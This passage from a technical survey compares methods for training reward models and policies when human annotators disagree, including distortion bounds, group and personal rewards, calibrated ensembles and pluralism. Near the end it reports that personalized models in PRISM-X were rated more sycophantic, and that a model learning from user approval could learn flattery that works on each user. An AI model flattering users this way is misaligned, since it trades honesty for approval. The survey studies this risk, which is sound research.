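In TWO DISSENTERS, a third of the annotators rank response a last, but the lottery always picks it. It would do the same if a had won each contest by 51% to 49%. Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is tied, Nash learning mixes responses exactly when there is no majority winner. They present the mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but whether it happens depends on which responses win majorities, not on how large the minority is. A developer who wants the preferences of a third of people to determine a third of the output needs a different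 rule.

In TWO CAMPS, every margin is 0, so nobody can win or lose the game and every lottery is optimal, including always choosing a, always choosing c, and any mixture. If one more person joined the first camp, a would get all the probability. In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting from the old model. When every margin is 0, only the penalty affects training, so the model doesn't change. Its old mix of responses then decides an issue on which the annotators gave no guidance.

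Acceptability ratings can provide some guidance here, by showing whether both camps would accept b.

Maximal lotteries avoid one weakness of the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues note that adding exact copies of a response doesn't change how the lottery treats the others, although adding near-copies can.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

Distortion measures how much average utility a training method can lose because people's choices don't show how strongly they feel. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any single policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that the method's policy could give people as little as half the average utility of the best policy.

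Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give every response a utility between 0 and 1 for each person. The chance that someone prefers y to z is σ(k(u(y) − u(z))), where u is that person's utility and a larger k makes their choices more consistent. With unlimited data, the worst-case distortion of Nash learning is

D(k) = (k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)).

Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the old model, the distortion of Bradley-Terry training is at most D(k)².

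| k | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Bradley-Terry training, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for Bradley-Terry training may be well below the upper bound, but for large k it is at least about k, twice the figure for Nash learning. The losses grow as people become more consistent, because someone who always picks the better response reveals nothing about how much better it is.

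With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee better than D(k). Suppose 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With k = 5, people's choices between any two responses split almost exactly 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others 0.08, but nothing in the data identifies it. If there are many responses, any method will probably miss it and lose a factor of about 2.5 in average utility.

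A limit on drift from the old model makes Bradley-Terry training much worse. In a case that Gölz and colleagues construct, most comparisons are against a response c that the old model almost never writes. The limit keeps c rare, so the choice is in effect between a and b, whose scores come mainly from their records against c. A tiny minority that loves b gives it the better record, so training favours b even though a has a far higher average utility. The distortion can grow exponentially with k, and it is unbounded if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently.

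Nash learning keeps its bound of D(k) in all these cases because it compares a and b directly. The exponential example requires a large mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the old model generates, which gives developers a reason to collect comparisons on their own model's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad Bradley-Terry training can be without such a mismatch.

Agreement improves the guarantee. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, calculate how much people lose on average by sharing one policy instead of each getting their favourite response. They prove that a policy no other can beat in the average comparison, such as the ideal result of Nash learning, falls short of the best single policy by at most D(k) − 1 times that loss. Suppose k is 5, people's favourites are worth 0.90 on average, and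 the best single policy is worth 0.85. The policy then falls short by at most 1.53 × 0.05 ≈ 0.08, which guarantees 0.77, while the general bound guarantees only 0.34. This improvement depends on agreement about the best response, which an agreement score over all pairs may not reflect.

Distortion doesn't measure how utility is divided between people. Brodkey and colleagues describe two groups of equal size and two responses, where each group values its favourite at 1 and the other response at 0. Any policy shared by both groups has an average utility of 1/2, so even one that always produces the first group's favourite has a perfect distortion of 1. Developers can use distortion to compare training methods, but not to judge whether one policy is fair or whether people should share one at all.

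### Dropping split prompts or calling them ties

A developer can also keep the rule and remove the pairs that divide annotators from the data. If the disagreement comes from careless answers or unclear prompts, this removes noise with little effort. It can also prevent the unanimity failures described above. If only unanimous pairs remain, and a linear model can represent some annotator's ranking, that model orders every remaining pair the way the annotators do.

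But filtering removes a larger share of the minority's labels than of the majority's. Suppose 60% of people prefer y to z, and the developer keeps a pair only if three random annotators agree. They all choose y 21.6% of the time and all choose z 6.4% of the time. The developer therefore discards 72% of such pairs, and the minority's share of the labels falls from 40% to 23%.

The reward model still scores responses to a disputed prompt that was dropped from its training data, using what it learned from other prompts. Dropping the prompt therefore doesn't make the model neutral on it. If people disagree mainly about refusals, for example, the model's behaviour on refusals will come from data about something else.

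One kind of filtering can have the opposite effect and help people with strong preferences. Shirali and colleagues propose collecting one answer from every group on each pair and keeping only the unanimous votes. The odds that one person chooses y over z are exp(r(y) − r(z)). Multiplying these odds across the groups gives the odds that a unanimous vote favours y, which equal the exponential of the summed reward gaps. Unanimous votes are therefore more likely to favour the response with the higher average reward.

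In the example of three groups and three summary lengths, groups B and C each prefer medium summaries to long ones by 1 point, while group A prefers long ones by 3. The three groups unanimously choose long 6.9% of the time and medium 2.5% of the time. Long summaries therefore get more unanimous votes than medium ones, and they also have a higher average reward, although two of the three groups prefer medium. This happens because people choose against a weak preference more often than against a strong one.

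The method discards 91% of the votes in this example, and it would fail if everyone always chose their preferred response. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any direct training method of the same general form must discard every split vote to find the best policy. In a test with three simulated groups, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. The researchers kept drawing simulated answers until all three groups agreed, which would be expensive with people.

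Down-weighting contested pairs is milder than dropping them. If the weight is the squared majority margin, an 80–20 pair counts 36 times as much as a 55–45 pair. When a prompt has only two responses and their scores are free to vary, the weight doesn't change the fitted gap between them. But in a real reward model, pairs with strong agreement gain influence over the shared parameters, and people who often disagree with a slightly larger group lose influence along with that group.

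Another option is to record every split pair as half a win for each response, which makes the penalty smallest when the two scores are equal. This stops policy training from turning a small majority into near-certainty. The next table shows the effect for a 60–40 split, with β = 10 and an old model that wrote both responses equally often.

| Treatment of the pair | Fitted score gap | Majority's response in the output |
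|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | 0.41 | 98% |
| Keep only unanimous votes of three | 1.22 | Over 99.99% |
| Record a tie | 0 | 50% |
| Drop it | Depends on other prompts | Depends on other prompts |

The 50% comes from the old model. If that model wrote the minority's response nine times out of ten, a tie would preserve that rate, and the larger group would lose its advantage even though the smaller group had no better claim. If a ties with b and b ties with c, then a and c must also have equal scores, even if 69% of people prefer a to c.

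A tie works best when people have said they have no preference. It is harder to justify for opposed camps, because it records a serious conflict as indifference. A developer should find out which case applies before relabelling anything, by repeating questions and giving people an option to decline.

### Matching the rule to the diagnosis

The table is for cases where the developer has already decided that people's preferences should settle the question. More than one diagnosis can apply to the same prompt.

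| Diagnosis | Rule for a single policy | Remaining objection |
|---|---|---|
| Near-unanimity | Ordinary reward model, with a check for reversed unanimous preferences | The few dissenters get almost nothing, and everyone may share a mistake |
| Shared scoring plus noise | Reward model trained on every label | Any lasting disagreement mistaken for noise disappears from the output |
| Lasting differences, with answers linked to annotators | Average reward | It treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences |
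| Lasting differences, with anonymous answers | Nash learning, until linked answers are available | It can miss a minority with much more at stake |
| Majority winner | Maximal lottery, which always chooses the winner | A 51% majority can take everything |
| Cycle among the leading responses | Maximal lottery | Whichever response a user gets, a majority prefers another |
| Two opposed camps | A response that both accept, if there is one | If there isn't one, any choice favours a camp or relies on the old model's habits |
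| Wide spread of opinions | Average reward if measurable, otherwise a widely acceptable response | Many people get a response they rank low |
| No preference | Train towards a tie | The old model's habits decide what users see |

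## Keeping several targets instead of one

If the checks find lasting groups with opposing preferences or a wide spread of opinions, a developer doesn't have to train towards a single target. Some methods keep the disagreement in the reward model, as a spread of scores for each response, a small set of competing rewards, or a separate reward for each group or person. Methods that preserve more of the disagreement need more data about which annotator made each choice. Much of the evidence for group and personal rewards comes from simulated annotators, and recent tests on real people's choices found much smaller benefits.

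### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced the approach to deal with hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing. In one version, the model gives each response an average score r and a variance v. The chance that someone prefers a to b is then

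Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / √(v(a) + v(b))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a's average is 1 point above b's. If both variances are 0.25, the model predicts that 92% of people prefer a. If a's variance is 4, it predicts 69%. A smaller gap between the averages would explain that one result equally well, so the model has to infer the variance from how a does against many other responses.

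The test of this method used HH, a dataset that combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. The response text explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness labels alone, 77% when it learned from the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% when it learned from both. The lower figure for the combined labels suggests that they followed two standards, even though the training data didn't show which standard applied to each label. As with any method that uses anonymous choices, the unexplained variation could still come from noise.

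A developer can avoid contested responses by scoring each response near the bottom of its predicted range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the most cautious distributional model. The cautious model's accuracy on helpfulness was 2 percentage points lower.

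The same caution can hurt a minority. In an example from the paper, a college-admissions chatbot learns mostly from high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to a fifth of students and −1 to the rest, and leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Including it has a higher average value (1.2), but its lowest value is −1, so a cautious rule leaves it out.

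Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on every annotator's label, including ties and the strength of each preference. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier to predict how often annotators would give a response each mark from 1 to 5. It flags responses likely to get both 1s and 5s. The table gives results on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Detection is again the chance of telling a diverging pair from an agreed one, and guessing scores 0.5.

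| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
| 2023 method | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Improved average and variance | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Classifier for marks | – | – | 66% | 0.65 |

Zhang and colleagues report an improvement in detection of 0.16 over single-score models, but the improvement over the 2023 method is at most 0.08. A score of 0.65 is good enough to choose prompts for further labelling, but not to decide which prompts divide people.

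### Matching vote shares with several rewards

An ensemble of reward models gives a developer rival views to train towards, because each model ranks the responses in its own way. A spread of scores shows only that people disagree about a response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward models that favour one response equals the share of people who do. If 70% of people prefer y to z, models with 70% of the total weight must score y higher. The method needs several annotators per pair, but not their identities.

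Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for a single prompt, but a small ensemble can come close. Suppose a developer could copy the preferences of 25 people drawn at random. If a share p of the population prefers y to z, the expected squared error for that pair is p(1 − p)/25, which is at most 0.01. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of rewards needed depends on the permitted error, not on the size of the population.

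The reward models are trained one at a time, each fitted to the error left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, ensembles of two to four rewards matched held-out vote shares better than any single ranking could. A single ranking is easy to beat on divisive pairs, because it represents a 60–40 split as 100–0.

A calibrated ensemble doesn't show which groups exist. For example, an ensemble of two rewards, one ranking the responses *abc* and the other *cba*, is perfectly calibrated for both TWO CAMPS and ALL ORDERS. Halpern and colleagues accept this ambiguity and look for any ensemble that fits. Such an ensemble could contain a reward that most people would reject, so they also prove a limit on how much calibration can worsen when a developer removes these outliers.

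### One reward per group

If the dataset records who made each choice, a developer can train a reward model for each group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) finds the groups and their rewards together. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its members' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It always returns as many groups as the developer asked for, so the developer still needs to check the groups on new questions.

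Max-min training then combines the group rewards into one policy. At each step it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that reward.

The main tests used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. A single reward model correctly predicted one group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the other group was ten times as large. GPT-4 also compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. On one dataset, the max-min model won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained on a single reward from the ten-to-one data won 55% and 45%.

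However, the max-min rewards were trained on groups of equal size. A single reward trained on equal groups won 56% and 52%, so balanced data accounts for part of the advantage. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that max-min training serves a minority worse as its share of the data shrinks, probably because its reward model has too little minority data to learn from. It proposes learning features that all the groups share. *MPO* (2025) adds that max-min training takes a lot of compute and that competing objectives can make it unstable.

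The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups. Suppose young people value response y at 4 and older people value it at 0, while everyone values z at 1.5. If the groups are young and old, y's lowest group average is 0, so max-min training favours z. If the same people are instead grouped into two regions, each half young and half old, y averages 2 in both, so max-min training favours y.

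Max-min training also has to compare rewards between groups, which requires a common zero point, as in the example of Ana and Ben. Brodkey and colleagues describe an alternative, Group Robust Preference Optimization, which gives the policy the group's identity as an input and minimizes the highest training loss among the groups. This avoids the need for a common zero point, but a group whose members often contradict themselves will have a high loss however well the model serves it.

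A developer can also keep the group rewards separate. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 simulated raters and 971 comparisons. Twenty raters preferred concise responses, 20 preferred detailed ones and 20 preferred technical ones, with 80% to 85% consistency. A single reward predicted 46.9% of choices, and one reward per cluster predicted 67.9%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

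These numbers probably overstate the benefit for real data. The single reward was a weak baseline because it did worse than chance. The clusters only partly matched the true groups, even though response length largely defined those groups and was an input to the clustering method. All three groups were the same size, although Gopinadh and colleagues describe a majority that dominates two minorities.

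### One reward per person

Groups work poorly when nearly everyone has different tastes. A developer can instead describe each person by a mixture of a few shared basis rewards. Person i's reward for response y is

r_i(y) = w_i1 · b_1(y) + … + w_iK · b_K(y),

where b_1 to b_K are the basis rewards and the w's are that person's weights. All annotators help to train the basis, so adding a new person means estimating only K numbers.

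*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses such reward models as a jury. The language model proposes several responses, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks one. When society's values change, the developer keeps the basis and fits weights for new jurors.

Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-set weights on six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. With 20 comparisons per person, the fitted models ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs correctly. The models used the same six concerns as their basis rewards, so the test shows that 20 comparisons can be enough when the basis is right, but not that real preferences have such a basis.

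The juries had 30 members. When all jurors came from the same century, four voting rules picked the same response in seven of nine cases, but with mixed juries they agreed in only one of three. On a question about gender equality, for example, the Borda and Copeland rules picked one response, while plurality and instant-runoff voting picked another. Personal rewards therefore don't remove the need to choose a voting rule when everyone has to share one response.

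*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane, Freedman and colleagues, November 2026) looked for personal preferences in real data by splitting each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. For 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the shared part predicted about 67% of choices, 3 percentage points more than the original reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Fitting personal weights for new people from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even 50 comparisons brought no gain. The personal part was no more useful on PRISM.

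The method can find personal preferences if they are strong enough. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences for two groups in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Weaker preferences, or ones that the model's features don't capture, could still exist. People may also disagree consistently about one prompt in ways that don't carry over to other prompts.

They also found that a bug had inflated earlier results for LoRe, a published method of this kind. Its code stored chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the formatting. Fixing the bug reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%. *EXACT* (2026) reports similarly low accuracy, 50% to 59% depending on the base model, for a reward model trained on each person's roughly 20 PRISM comparisons.

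### Testing personal models on real users

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalization on the people who had supplied the data. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, returned and talked with four models without knowing which was which.

| Model | Favourite after one response | Rating compared with the original model (0–100 scale) |
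|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the user in the instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Training on everyone's pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Training that also learns each user's preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Personalized training raised ratings only 1.46 points above pooled training, so most of the benefit came from learning from a diverse group. Changing tastes probably don't explain the small difference, since 92% of participants said their original description of how AI should behave still fit them. The model that received a description of the user wrote shorter responses, which accounts for much of its poor result.

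Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four models in nearly the same order as the real participants did. But given a participant's conversations, GPT-4o identified that person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated annotators can therefore help to compare methods overall, but their judgments are weak evidence that a method serves individuals.

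### Three forms of pluralism

A developer who has several rewards still has to decide what each user sees. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism, listed in the table.

| Form | Response to "Is it wrong to eat meat?" | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The range of reasonable positions | False balance between strong and weak positions |
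| Steerable | An answer from the perspective the user asks for | Stereotypes of the people who hold it |
| Distributional | One position, given as often as people in some population hold it | Harmful views appear in proportion to their popularity |

A calibrated ensemble can support all three. The developer trains a policy on each reward in the ensemble, then shows or merges all the policies' answers, picks the policy that suits the user, or draws one at random according to its weight. Halpern and colleagues caution that a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, may be safer on highly contested issues.

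Overton pluralism depends on what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues include answers with suggestive but inconclusive evidence, and answers that a significant part of the population accepts. A common myth could qualify on popularity alone, so answers to factual questions should have to meet the evidence test. Overton pluralism doesn't always require several rewards. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined a base model with separate models for different communities.

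Steerable pluralism includes personalization, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out. It suits questions of taste, provided the model knows what the user wants.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a population or keeping variety in creative writing, but it doesn't match answers to users. If 70% of people want one answer and 30% want the other, drawing answers at random in those proportions would satisfy 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of users, while always giving the majority's answer would satisfy 70%. The developer also has to choose which population to match.

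### Asking what the user meant

When a prompt is ambiguous, asking the user what they meant is better than any of these methods, because the user can settle the question in one reply. In one of the diverging pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined, a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server's qualities, and the other imitated its command line. Annotators who disagree about such a pair may have the same values but guess differently about what the user wanted.

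Automated judges can penalize models for asking clarifying questions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on underspecified prompts, a judge gave responses that covered several readings an average of 8.48 out of 10, and clarifying questions 6.94. In WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, they found six underspecified prompts on which a model had asked for clarification, and the question lost on five of them. Scoring only the first reply captures the drawback of asking a question but not the benefit, so a fairer test would let the user answer and then score the final response.

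If each interpretation of a request needs only a short answer, the model can cover them all. A clarifying question is more useful before a long task, where a wrong guess would waste more of the user's time.

### Matching the method to the diagnosis

| What the checks found | What to try | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Camps that persist on new questions | One reward per group, with users choosing between the policies | Choices linked to annotators |
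| A wide spread, with stable individual tastes | Personal weights on shared basis rewards | Many choices from each person |
| A wide spread in anonymous data | A calibrated ensemble | Several annotators per pair |
| A prompt with several valid readings | A clarifying question, or an answer to each reading | The reasons for disagreement |
| Disagreement of an unknown kind | A distributional reward model, to select prompts for more labelling | Several annotators per pair |

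Before building personal models, a developer should predict each person's held-out choices with the shared reward, with that person's own weights, and with someone else's weights. If the person's own weights don't predict best, there is no reason to collect more personal data.

### The costs of personalization

Personal models need enough choices from each user, and new users have made none. They also require the developer to store users' preferences, which could reveal their politics, religion or health. Participants in PRISM-X rated methods that asked for their preferences as more acceptable (an average of 74.2 out of 100) than methods that inferred them (52.5), and rated inferences from physiological responses and psychological traits lowest. Letting users state their preferences, see what the system has stored and delete it would address some of the privacy concern.

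Another drawback is flattery. Automated graders rated the two fine-tuned models in PRISM-X 0.5 points more sycophantic than the others on a 10-point scale, and more inclined to present themselves as a friend. People gave higher ratings to conversations with these traits, even after Kirk and colleagues accounted for length. Pooled training had this problem too, so personalization isn't the only cause, but a model that learns from each user's approval could learn which compliments work on that user. Developers should test for sycophancy separately, because users rate sycophantic conversations more highly.

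Personal models could also create echo chambers, which is one reason Halpern and colleagues prefer a small ensemble to a separate model for each person. A user who wants only agreeable political answers might be happier with a model that provides them, but would have their mistaken beliefs challenged less often.

Some disputes need one common rule, because a response to one person can affect others. Letting a user choose a more permissive model doesn't resolve a dispute over whether to give them instructions for making a weapon, and members of an online forum can't each have their own moderation policy for the same post. The developer can still use group or personal rewards to find out who would object and how strongly, but must then combine them into a single decision.
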